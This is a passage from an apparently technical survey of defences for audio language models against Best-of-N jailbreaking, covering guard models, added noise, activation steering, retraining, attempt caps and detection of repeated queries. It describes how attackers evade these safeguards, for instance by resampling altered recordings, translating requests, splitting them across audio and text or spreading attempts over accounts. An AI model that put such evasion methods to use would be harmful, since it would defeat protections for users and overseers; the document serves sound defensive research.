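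Screening also slows the conversation. The votes can run in parallel, but each includes written reasoning, and the evaluator can't judge the full request until the speaker has finished. Developers would need to measure this delay and how often the evaluator blocks harmless noisy recordings.

### Keeping the verdict separate from the answer

DATDP uses a separate model to judge the prompt. Some other defences prompt the target model to assess a request and then answer it in a single reply, so each new attempt produces a new safety verdict as well as a new answer.

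Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on text models, using a published self-check called SAGE. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. But after 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, 12 of the requests had got past SAGE at least once. The attacker used the same prompt for every attempt at a given request, so the variation came from sampling.

A leak of 0.2% sounds small, but if every attempt at a request has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

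$$1-0.998^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

The measured 12% is lower because some requests were broken more than once. A 0.2% success rate over 10,000 attempts is about 20 successes, and these fell on 12 requests. When Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, the number of broken requests fell from 12 to none with SAGE and from 97 to 74 without it.

Llama Guard 3, a separate guard that screened prompts before they reached Gemma, did worse on single attempts but slightly better over 100 attempts per request. It stopped 95.6% of attempts, and 10 requests got through at least once. If its misses had been independent, a 4.4% miss rate would have let nearly every request through at least once. But this guard always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so its roughly 440 misses were concentrated on a few requests.

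Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate, deterministic screen, which always gives the same verdict on the same input. An attacker then can't get a different verdict by resubmitting the same request, but may still get one by changing it. On Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard in front, the number of broken requests rose from 13 to 57 when the attacker varied the wording inside an otherwise fixed template.

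Best-of-N audio attacks change the input on every attempt, so even a deterministic audio guard makes a new decision each time. Transcription could remove much of this variation before it reaches the guard. A defender can check by transcribing 100 altered copies of a request and counting the distinct transcripts. Fewer distinct transcripts give the attacker fewer chances to find one that the guard misjudges. This check is important because normalisation can leave every copy distinct. When Zhang and colleagues standardised capitals and spacing in their scrambled text prompts, all 100 prompts in each set were still different.

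A separate screen adds delay, computation and false refusals, none of which Zhang and colleagues measured. Feng and colleagues found that VoiceShield took only 0.136 seconds per request. On requests that all ten models refused, it reduced the average total time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because blocked requests never reached the audio model. Larger guards take longer. If a deterministic guard that reads transcripts blocks a harmless request, it will block it again when the user repeats the same words.

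### Guards that combine several signals

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, combine an audio guard with a transcript guard. One part listens for sounds such as gunfire and for certain voices, including children's and celebrities'. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text. Rules then combine their scores. A rule applies only if

$$s_k \ge \tau_k \quad\text{and}\quad c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell$$

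for every sound score $s_k$ and content score $c_\ell$ that it uses, where each $\tau$ is a threshold. A rule against sexual content in a child's voice, for example, needs a high score for both. This allows the system to block combinations that are harmful only together, but an attacker can escape such a rule by lowering either score. In most Best-of-N tests the harm is in the words, so the transcript part would do most of the work.

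AudioGuard averaged 87.1% accuracy across seven test sets, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 acting as a guard. The scoring favours AudioGuard, because an answer generally had to identify both the sound risk and the content risk correctly. On content risk alone, AudioGuard scored 89.5% on *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, slightly below Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio, which both scored about 90%.

When Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into recordings, AudioGuard's combined accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%. Training the text classifier on transcripts of synthetic speech, with transcription errors left in, raised its accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8%. Other languages were a larger problem. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 in English, 0.68 in German and 0.56 in Hindi, so an attacker could exploit the gap by translating requests.

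AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording on a local machine and Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds over the internet, so the times are not directly comparable. Kang and colleagues did not test repeated attempts, so the four-point fall in average accuracy under noise doesn't show whether the same recordings are misclassified every time or whether nearly any request would get through if an attacker tried enough noisy versions.

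Yang, Zhang and colleagues designed SALMONN-Guard to check audio and any accompanying text together (*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, 2025). It targets attacks that split a harmful request between the two, such as a recorded conversation about a weapon followed by a typed question about "the device mentioned in the discussion". A guard that checks only text would not flag that question.

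The attack success rate was 66% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own protections active, and about 20% with SALMONN-Guard. These rates aren't comparable with most jailbreak results because, for two of the three kinds of attack, Yang and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a recording was suitable for a young child, and counted a wrong answer as a success. Their attacker also doesn't search through repeated queries, so the 20% is weak evidence of how the guard would perform against Best-of-N. The guard's training set contained 8,545 harmful examples and only 1,828 harmless ones, so its benign refusal rate is especially important to check.

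A guard can also use the audio model's internal state. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) trains a small classifier on the vectors from one layer of LLaMA-Omni, an open audio model. The guard therefore needs no separate transcription step and can use what the target model has extracted from the sound. The classifier was trained on synthetic English speech, and many of its tests were text benchmarks read by the same synthesiser. Those tests measure whether it recognises harmful words in clear speech. Testing it against Best-of-N would also require altered recordings and a way to include the classifier's verdict in the attack loop.

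### The cost to harmless requests

Nearly any guard can be made stricter, as Ranjan and colleagues did by lowering their guard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. This reduced missed attacks from 2.33% to 1.55% but tripled false alarms from 0.15% to 0.45%. Even low false-alarm rates matter because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. If 1,000 requests in a million were harmful, the stricter guard would catch about 985 of them and wrongly block about 4,500 harmless requests.

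Much greater strictness can help against repetition. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, searched for instructions that would keep a text guard's rate of missed attacks below a chosen limit. They tested the guards on malicious instructions hidden in documents, first with one attempt and then with up to 100:

| Instructions for the guard | Missed, 1 attempt | Missed, repeated attempts | Harmless inputs allowed |
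|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a 10% limit on missed attacks | 2% | At most 7% after 100 | 58% |
| MIPROv2, a search for the best average performance | 37% | 80% after 40 | 88% |

The first guard let through 2% of attempts. If those failures had been independent, about 87% of attacks would have got through within 100 tries. The measured figure was 7%, so the guard blocked most attacks in nearly every version. But it also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, almost as many as the defensive prompt did on the audio models.

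Jawad and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for the 10% limit, but only for single attempts drawn from the same population as the test data. They present the result for 100 attempts as a separate check. They also count an attack as missed if the guard allows even one version, whether or not the model behind it would have refused.

To compare two defences fairly, an evaluator first needs to match their benign refusal rates, for example by adjusting each guard until it blocks 2% of the same harmless requests. The evaluator can then compare attack success rates at N. Defensive prompts have no threshold to adjust, but an evaluator can try several versions and plot the benign refusal rate and attack success rate of each.

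The measured rate of false alarms can depend as much on which harmless requests are tested as on which guard is used. VoiceShield flagged one of 647 safe recordings in its developers' test, where typical requests were to set a timer or tell a joke. It blocked at least 14 of the 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which deal with the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones. A useful test set for a voice product would include both everyday requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

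## Processing the audio and retraining the model

Instead of adding a guard, a developer can process each recording before it reaches the model, adjust the model's internal activity while it answers, or retrain it. Each method can stop Best-of-N jailbreaking only if it lowers the single-attempt success probability, $p$, for new random versions of a request. Most published tests instead use optimised noise, which an attacker computes from the model's weights for a particular recording or set of recordings. A defence can make that noise ineffective without making the model better at refusing.

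### Adding noise

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) proposed an early defence of this kind. The Amazon team trained its own speech models and jailbroke them with barely perceptible optimised noise. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average when the attacker had full access to the model, and 10% when the noise was computed on a different model. The defence adds random white noise to every incoming recording. A speech encoder tolerates random noise fairly well, but the optimised noise depends on precise values at each point of the waveform, so the white noise disrupts it. Louder white noise gives more protection.

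It also makes speech harder to understand. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, measured how well Qwen2-Audio transcribed speech and answered questions about audio after different kinds of processing:

| Processing | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Chat score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
| Noise removal | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |
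| Weakest added noise | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
| Strongest added noise | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |

Even the weakest noise quadrupled the errors on harder speech, so people whose speech the model already transcribes badly would probably lose the most.

Djanibekov and colleagues argue that a defence that stops an attacker with full access to the model will also stop weaker attackers. That is reasonable for a weaker version of the same attack, but Best-of-N is a different attack. In their tests, optimised noise succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni, while random noise never succeeded on either. The defences therefore had no successful random alterations to stop. But if each of the 246 requests had one attempt, zero successes is still compatible with an average $p$ of up to about 1.2%, which is enough for an attacker who can try many times.

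### Random processing and fresh draws

Successful Best-of-N recordings are brittle, so added noise would probably stop many saved ones from working. New ones are another matter. Let $q(a)$ be the chance that recording $a$ gets a harmful answer. If the service adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to every recording, the single-attempt success probability becomes

$$p' = \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[q(a+\varepsilon)\right].$$

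If the noise turns each recording into another that is as likely to work as the attacker's typical draw, then $p' = p$ and the attacker is no worse off.

In the earlier example, 1 version in 100 works half the time and the rest never work. If the defence adds noise that fully reshuffles which versions work, the success rate of replaying a saved attack falls from 50% to 0.5%. A developer who tested the defence only by replaying saved attacks would therefore measure a 99% drop in success. But an attacker who tried 500 new versions would still have a 92% chance of at least one success, the same as without the noise.

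The noise can help an attacker who doesn't use augmentation. In this example, an attacker who sends one version of a recording 500 times has about a 1% chance of success without the noise. With the noise, the service creates a new version on every attempt, and the chance rises to 92%. Real noise would vary the recordings less than this example assumes, but any random processing gives the attacker some variation. A service could avoid this by deriving the noise from the file itself, so that the same file always gets the same noise, but an attacker who changes the file would still get different noise.

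Brittleness helps the defender more if the service runs the model on several noisy copies of a recording and takes a vote. Randomised smoothing does this with many copies, but Peri and colleagues simplified the method to run the model only once. Suppose a model would comply with 15% of the noisy copies of a harmful recording. If the service answers only when the model complies with at least three of five copies, and the results are independent, the attack succeeds 2.7% of the time. By the same rule, a harmless request that the model refuses on 5% of copies would be refused about 0.1% of the time.

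Voting multiplies the computation by five. As with the votes in DATDP, it also weakens the defense against any recording that works on most copies, which is the kind a Best-of-N attacker would be searching for.

### Undoing the attacker's changes

Noise-removal software typically estimates the background sound and subtracts it. In Djanibekov and colleagues' tests, this alone raised the share of optimised attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%. But speeding up a recording or raising its pitch adds no separate noise to subtract, so the software passes the altered speech on. It may also keep a competing voice, because it is designed to preserve speech. Noise removal is better suited to background noise than to the other five augmentations in the original Best-of-N attack.

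A service could try to reverse the other changes. Volume is the easiest, because scaling every recording to the same loudness undoes most volume changes, apart from clipping and rounding. Speed is harder, because the service could estimate the speaking rate and stretch the recording to a standard one, but the estimate would differ slightly each time. Pitch has no correct value to restore. The processed copies would therefore be similar but not identical, and Hughes and colleagues found that even two files that sounded the same could succeed at different rates.

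Compressing the recording as an MP3 or AAC file discards fine detail and can disrupt optimised noise, but it barely changes the recording's speed or pitch. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested its attack against both formats and other defences, and concluded that audio models need more effective protection.

Transcription removes more of the variation than any of these methods, since all copies with the same transcript become identical. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen2-Audio by first transcribing the input with Whisper. The share of unsafe replies fell from 42.5% to 3.2% on multi-speaker dialogues that hide a harmful request, but rose from 16.7% to 31.1% on a set that includes multilingual attacks and disguised wording. Transcription removes tricks that depend on sound, but it preserves those that depend on words and may even make them easier for the model to follow.

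### Adding a signal that triggers refusals

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a carefully designed signal instead of random noise. The signal is the same for every recording and makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Because it doesn't vary, resubmitting a recording doesn't give an attacker a new random variation to try. The service adds the signal last, so an attacker can't speed it up or shift its pitch.

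The team computes the signal once for each model, using the model's weights:

1. Take 50 spoken harmful requests and apply three known jailbreaks to them.
2. For each frequency band $f$ of the Mel spectrogram, measure how strongly changes affect refusals ($g_f^{\text{safe}}$) and transcription ($g_f^{\text{speech}}$).
3. Keep the bands with the highest ratio $g_f^{\text{safe}}/(g_f^{\text{speech}}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For most models, the team kept 48 of 128.
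4. Adjust the signal in those bands, within a size limit, until the model tends to answer the jailbreaks with a fixed apology.

These are the average attack success rates on four open models:

| Attack | No defence | Random noise | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave: optimised sound at the end | 53.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave-P: optimised noise throughout | 68.5% | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| Gupta et al.: optimised sound at the start | 29.3% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
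| PAIR: repeatedly reworded request | 39.1% | 35.5% | 26.3% |
| ICA: text examples of compliance | 18.3% | 21.2% | 10.9% |
| PAP: persuasive wording | 41.2% | 42.9% | 36.0% |
| Average | 41.6% | 25.4% | 14.6% |

The paper's abstract gives an average of 4.6%, but that figure is for AdvWave alone. Both defences worked far better against optimised sound than against changes of wording, which is direct evidence that a defence against optimised noise may not cover attacks thought to be weaker. None of the six attacks repeatedly applies random augmentations, as Best-of-N does. Best-of-N changes the sound, like the first three attacks, but it doesn't depend on a precise pattern that another signal could disrupt.

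An attacker who knows about the signal can also work around it. When Jin and colleagues optimised AdvWave against LLaMA-Omni with the signal already in place, the attack succeeded roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with 2.9% for an attacker who didn't know about it. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against the other defences. Smoothing the waveform strengthened the attack when the attacker took it into account. The team suggests that smoothing worked like data augmentation and made the optimised sound more robust.

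On Qwen2-Audio, ALMGuard raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 8.7% and lowered the chat score from 6.25 to 5.69. Applying the signal to all the bands would have raised the error rate to 26.9% and given similar protection against the two AdvWave attacks. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the smaller set of bands didn't stop attacks based on wording, so ALMGuard used all 128, and the chat score fell from 7.26 to 6.02.

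Chat scores can hide excess refusals. In *SARSteer*, a defensive prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate from 1.2% to only 2.6% on a general audio test, but from 21.6% to 63.6% on harmless questions worded like harmful ones.

### Adjusting the model's internal activity

As a model processes a recording, each layer computes numbers called activations. Djanibekov and colleagues reasoned that optimised noise might work through a small share of neurons that are especially sensitive to it. Their method, SPIRIT, compares activations for clean and attacked recordings, ranks the neurons by the average difference, and intervenes on those at the top of the list. They tried between 0.1% and 20% of neurons, and three interventions:

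- Patching replaces each sensitive activation with its value for the clean recording.
- Pruning sets it to zero.
- Bias addition adds 1 to it.

Patching worked best, stopping up to 99% of the optimised attacks. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language model left the chat score almost unchanged, at 6.80, and raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.6% to 3.2%. Adding a bias in the audio encoder ruined transcription, with a word error rate of 86%.

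Djanibekov and colleagues got the 99% figure by taking the replacement activations from the original clean recording, which a real service wouldn't have. A service would instead use a copy cleaned by noise-removal software, as the team did when measuring the effect on ordinary speech. The safety and usefulness figures therefore come from two different set-ups. The grader also counted meaningless replies as safe, and the method triples the computation for each reply.

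SPIRIT would have the same weakness as noise removal against speed or pitch changes. The supposedly clean recording would still be fast or high-pitched, so patching would restore the activations of the altered request. The neurons that respond most to optimised noise may also differ from those that matter for random augmentation.

*SARSteer* doesn't need a clean recording. It adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model towards refusing. To find the vector, the researchers ran 100 spoken harmful requests through the model twice, once normally and once with the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that" appended. The difference between the average activations in each layer gives a refusal direction, $v$. The same procedure on 100 harmless requests gives the main directions in which ordinary activations vary, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. Removing those directions from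 $v$ is meant to protect harmless requests:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(I - UU^{\top})\,v.$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the push.

On plain spoken requests, this cut Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%. Vectors derived from differences between spoken requests had raised it to 84% or more. The rate fell less on some newer models, from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% on Voxtral Mini.

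The researchers also tested the defence on altered audio. On Qwen2-Audio, it cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to 7.2% with random noise and from 24.4% to 6.0% with optimised noise. The optimised attack was evidently weak, since the same requests succeeded more than twice as often without any noise. Tests of accent, emphasis and emotion used 50 recordings each and produced only two successes in total without the defence, so there was almost nothing for it to prevent.

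The random-noise result is the closest of these to Best-of-N, but it doesn't involve repeated attempts. Steering cut the rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 10.8%, lowering the odds about ninefold. As a rough estimate, if steering had the same effect on every recording, a request's $p$ would fall from 1% to about 0.11%. An attacker would then need about nine times as many attempts, and 7,200 would still almost certainly be enough.

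### Retraining the model to refuse

Too much safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this by training on matched pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each of 700 harmful questions as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them.

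Their training works on the model's final activation before it starts to answer. Qwen models usually begin a refusal with "I", so the team looked for the changes in activation that most increase the probability of that word. They combined these into a vector, $\Delta V$, and trained the model towards a new target for each question:

$$V_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases} V_{\text{original}} + \Delta V & \text{for a harmful question} \\ V_{\text{original}} - \Delta V & \text{for a harmless question.} \end{cases}$$

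Yang and colleagues' method penalizes large weight changes to help preserve the model's other abilities. Across three generations of Qwen audio models, it improved safety while raising refusals of harmless questions by only 0.88% on average. They designed it for plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks.

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered sound. At each step, the developer computes the noise $\delta$ that does most to prevent a refusal, within a size limit $\epsilon$, and then trains the weights $\theta$ to refuse anyway:

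$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_{\theta}(x+\delta)\right].$$

Here $L_{\theta}$ is low when the model refuses. Feng and colleagues report that Alexos and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a speech model using synthetic harmful requests, and that the resulting model was safer than one with standard safety training.

Small additive noise is a poor approximation of a change in speed. Playing a recording 1% faster moves the sound at the one-second mark by about 10 milliseconds, which is longer than a full cycle of a 120 Hz voice. The two recordings sound nearly identical, but the difference between their waveforms can be as large as the speech itself, far outside any limit meant to keep noise faint. A model adversarially trained on faint noise might still resist such changes, but its training objective doesn't cover them.

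Liao and colleagues' defence, AEGIS, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds two small trained parts. The first reads activations in a middle layer and gives a score, $g$, between 0 and 1, for how risky the request is. If the score is high enough, the second shifts activations in later layers towards a refusal, in proportion to $g$. They based this on their finding that simple classifiers could use middle-layer activations to separate successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, even though the model showed almost no tendency to refuse. This suggests that the activations contained information about the risk, though the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the unusual sound or structure of jailbreak recordings.

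Across six models and three sets of jailbreaks, AEGIS reduced unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when training left out the set being tested. It increased refusals of harmless requests by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The harmless test requests were synthetic speech, and the paper describes no distortion of them, so the risk score might still penalise honest users in noisy rooms.

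### A comparison on one model

Liao and colleagues also retrained three of the earlier defences on their own data and tested them on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns show the share of unsafe replies:

| Defence | AJailBench | Part of *JALMBench* | Multi-speaker dialogues | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | 48.1% |
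| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | 48.8% |
| *SARSteer* | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | 78.4% |
| Transcription first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | 38.2% |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 42.1% |

The AEGIS results in the table come from the version trained without the set under test. ALMGuard and the method by Yang and colleagues gave little or no protection. *SARSteer* reduced unsafe replies but led to refusals of more than three-quarters of harmless requests. This refusal rate conflicts with the method's own paper, in which three newer models refused at most 1.6% of harmless questions.

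Researchers may spend less effort tuning rival methods than their own, and the original papers used different data and graders. The *SARSteer* researchers had also found no benefit from the method by Yang and colleagues, but they trained it on only 100 requests and acknowledge that this probably explains the result. ALMGuard's weak result is less surprising, since even in its own paper it was much less effective against attacks based on wording. Still, the differences are large enough that developers should retest any of these defences on their own models before relying on published figures.

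### Training on augmented requests

The most direct response to Best-of-N would be to train on the kind of variation it uses. A developer can make many augmented copies of each harmful request and train the model to refuse all of them. For a harmful request $x$ and a random augmentation $a$, one possible objective is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_a\left[-\log P(\text{refusal}\mid a(x)) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid a(x))\big)\right].$$

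The first term rewards refusing each copy. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the model for responding differently to the copy than to the clean recording. This addresses the sensitivity to small changes that the attack exploits, and it adds no delay after training. It also doesn't require guessing which neurons or frequencies matter.

Harmless training requests need the same augmentations as harmful ones. Otherwise, the model could learn to refuse anything that sounds distorted. Yang and colleagues' matched pairs are a good starting point. In conventional safety training, their rewritten harmless questions reduced excess refusals by an average of 6.19% compared with randomly chosen harmless questions. If both requests in a pair had the same distortion, the model would have to rely on meaning to decide which one to refuse.

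A Best-of-N test before and after such training would provide direct evidence, but the defences above offer only indirect support. Adversarial training made one speech model safer, and AEGIS generalised to kinds of jailbreak left out of its training. Jin and colleagues found that smoothing made optimised sound more robust, which suggests that optimising over altered versions can have a broad effect, though in that case it helped the attacker.

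Retraining would have to lower $p$ dramatically to stop repeated attempts. If it cut a request's $p$ from 1% to 0.01%, an attacker with 7,200 attempts would still succeed 51% of the time. Such a large reduction is difficult because successful copies become rarer as $p$ falls. When $p$ is 0.1%, the model already refuses 999 copies in 1,000, so training on most random copies would change it little. The developer could run Best-of-N on its own model and train on the copies that succeed, but finding each one would take about 1,000 attempts.

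Some of the test should use requests, voices and augmentations left out of training, because an attacker can easily add a new effect. If 30,000 attempts with new recordings all fail, the 95% upper limit on the average $p$ is 1 in 10,000. With 150 requests, that is only 200 attempts each, so a few requests could still have a much higher $p$ than the average. Further training on harmless audio can weaken refusals, so the developer would need to repeat the test after each update.

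## The cost of attempts and limits on repetition

An attacker who keeps retrying a request uses more computing time, spends more money and risks detection by the service's monitoring. A developer who can't bring the single-attempt success probability $p$ close to zero can still make each attempt more computationally demanding, more expensive or easier to detect, or limit the number of attempts.

### Time and money

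Feng and colleagues timed their attacks on ten open models, using their own graphics processors. In the table, preparation includes rewriting, speech synthesis and audio editing. The last column divides the total time by the attack success rate, which gives the average time spent for each request that the attack broke:

| Attack | Preparation | Model and grader | Total per request | Time per success |
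|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, 1 attempt | 0.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.3 s | 47 s |
| Fictional framing, 1 attempt | 5.2 s | 6.8 s | 11.9 s | 32 s |
| Signal augmentation, 20 attempts | 33.5 s | 25.0 s | 58.5 s | 262 s |
| Speaker variation, 20 attempts | 43.5 s | 31.4 s | 74.8 s | 163 s |

By this measure, repetition was the slowest way to get a harmful answer and fictional framing was the fastest. But an attacker usually wants the answer to one particular request, and repetition may work where framing has failed.

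These times are unlikely to deter attackers. More than half of the time for the repeated attacks went on preparation, and an attacker can reuse the altered recordings against other models. The attempts are also independent, so an attacker with enough hardware or accounts can make many at once. At the measured rate of 2.9 seconds per attempt, making 7,200 attempts at one request with signal augmentation, one after another, would take almost six hours. This is a rough estimate, because 20 attempts took the models only about 8 to 10 times as long as one plain request. Commercial services would also run at different speeds.

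Hughes and colleagues published 2024 prices, and only for their text attacks, so the figures are not a guide to the cost of attacking a voice model today. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost $8.66 and reached a success rate of 49%, while 10,000 attempts cost $866 and reached 89%. The last 40 points or so took 99% of the money. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10,000 attempts cost $3,428 and reached only 50%. It is unclear from the price table whether these amounts cover one request or all 159, which makes a large difference to an attacker interested in only one.

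For the cheapest models, the grader accounted for 95% of the cost. An attacker or evaluator could save most of that by using a cheaper grader, at the risk of more false successes. An evaluator can estimate the cost of an audio test by first running a few hundred attempts on the actual service.

### The risk of detection

Repetition also gives a service more chances to notice an attack. If $p$ is 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, and 99 of them are failures that the service can log. Suppose a monitor has a probability $d$ of flagging each attempt, and the service closes the account after the first flag. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

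$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $d$ = 5%, this is about 17%, so a monitor that misses 95% of attempts would stop most attacks from a single account. The attacker would need about six accounts on average to succeed.

Closing accounts after one flag would also punish many honest users. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of losing the account. A service can reduce this risk by waiting for several flags. With a threshold of three flags in a day, an honest user who makes 50 requests a day would lose the account about once in 50,000 days, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts in a day would lose it 88% of the time.

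That calculation assumes that false flags are independent, and for some people they won't be. A nurse who often asks about overdoses could reach three flags in a morning. Account-level monitoring also works poorly when many people share one account, such as when a company builds a voice product on another developer's model. The developer may see thousands of customers as one user unless the company passes on an identifier for each. For these reasons, slowing an account's service or having a person review it is a safer first response than banning it.

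### Attempt caps

Capping attempts at 10 per request would reduce success to about 12% in the invented power-law example, where an attack succeeds on 30% of requests within 100 attempts and 50% within 1,000. But an attacker with 100 accounts could make 10 attempts from each, for a total of 1,000, and get back to 50%. If the cap resets every day, an attacker with one account could do the same in 100 days.

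The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account. Creating 100 accounts costs more on a service that requires a verified phone number or a payment card than on one that requires only an email address. This requirement also makes the service less accessible to people who don't have a phone number or card, or don't want to share one.

A cap as low as 10 can't apply to all requests, because many people use a voice assistant more than 10 times a day. The service has to count attempts at the same request, so it must recognise altered copies of it.

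### Recognising repeated queries

Most research on recognising repeated queries comes from image classification. Attackers make small changes to a picture until a classifier mislabels it, often sending thousands of similar pictures. Defences that look for runs of similar queries are called stateful because they keep a history of past queries.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of the pictures each account submits. A neural network turns each picture into a vector of 256 numbers, and the system measures the average distance from a new picture's vector to its 50 nearest neighbours in the account's history. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account.

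They trained the encoder on pairs of pictures, using this loss:

$$L = \|e_i-e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\right).$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the vectors for a picture and an altered copy of it, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the vectors for two different pictures. The first term pulls the vectors for a picture and its copy together, and the second pushes the vectors for different pictures at least $m$ apart. A developer could train a speech encoder the same way, using augmented recordings as the copies.

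One study counted how many accounts an attacker would lose. Two standard attacks triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections for each successful picture. The best disguise the study found reduced this to 97. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker would need more than a year to succeed from a single account without being detected.

This design would be slow to stop Best-of-N, because it can't flag an account until it has 50 queries to compare. In the power-law example, 50 attempts already succeed on about 24% of requests. An attacker can also spread the attempts over several accounts so that no account reaches 50.

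*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems. It keeps one history for all accounts and compares fingerprints instead of vectors. It rounds the pixel values, hashes many short segments of the picture, and keeps a small set of the hashes as the fingerprint. Two pictures that share enough hashes count as near-duplicates. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the tested attacks stopped succeeding when it rejected every query it detected.

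Later work found that these results depended on attackers who did little to adapt. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four such systems, including the two above, against attackers who adjusted to each system's responses. The best attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time on every system. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a more general weakness of comparing queries one pair at a time, because harmless queries can also look alike.

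Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explained why a better threshold can't solve both problems. Let $H$ be the encoder and $\tau$ the largest distance at which the system treats two queries as copies. Then

$$\text{detection rate}=P\big(\|H(x)-H(x')\|\le\tau\big),\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=P\big(\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\|\le\tau\big),$$

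where $x'$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated. Raising $\tau$ increases both rates. Hooda and colleagues proved an upper limit on the detection rate for any given false alarm rate, and found in experiments that the trade-off gets worse as the attacker's changes get larger.

### Applying this to speech

No one has published a test of any of these systems on an audio language model. Li and colleagues left speech to future work, and Feng and colleagues' 2026 survey of audio defences lists none that tracks past requests. Any estimate of how well tracking past requests would work against Best-of-N is therefore inferred from work on images.

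Best-of-N should in one respect be harder to detect than the image attacks, because its copies can vary more. The attacker only has to keep the words intelligible, so two copies can differ enough in speed, pitch and background to have very different waveforms. Image attacks have to keep the changes small so that the final picture still looks like the original.

Audio fingerprints like those used to identify songs would miss many of these copies. They typically record the pattern of peaks in a spectrogram, which survives moderate noise but shifts when the speed or pitch changes. They could also match background sound rather than speech, so two strangers with the same song playing in the background might appear to be repeating each other.

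Comparing the words works better, since they stay the same across signal augmentations. A service could transcribe each request and compare either the transcripts or vectors that represent their meaning. Comparing vectors would tolerate a few transcription errors and, with a multilingual encoder, could match a request to its translation. This matters because speaker variation can include a change of language.

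*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test on language models. Its system reads text requests from all users in one stream, without account information, and looks for harmful tasks that an attacker has split into innocent-looking parts. One encoder learns to group requests that serve the same harmful purpose, while a second keeps harmless requests on similar topics from triggering an alarm. The system detected more than 76% of the harmful purposes with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

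Repeated copies of one request should be easier to group than separate parts of a task, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. Their false positive rate of 0.2% could still be a problem on a large service, where it would mean wrongly flagging 2,000 of every million harmless requests.

A history shared by all users needs a very low rate of false matches. If two unrelated requests match with probability $f$ and the history contains $m$ requests, a new harmless request matches at least one of them with probability $1-(1-f)^m$. With $f$ at one in a million, the chance is 1 in 20,000 for a history of 50 requests and 63% for a history of a million. Many requests to voice assistants are also similar to each other; for example, thousands of people ask for a ten-minute timer every day.

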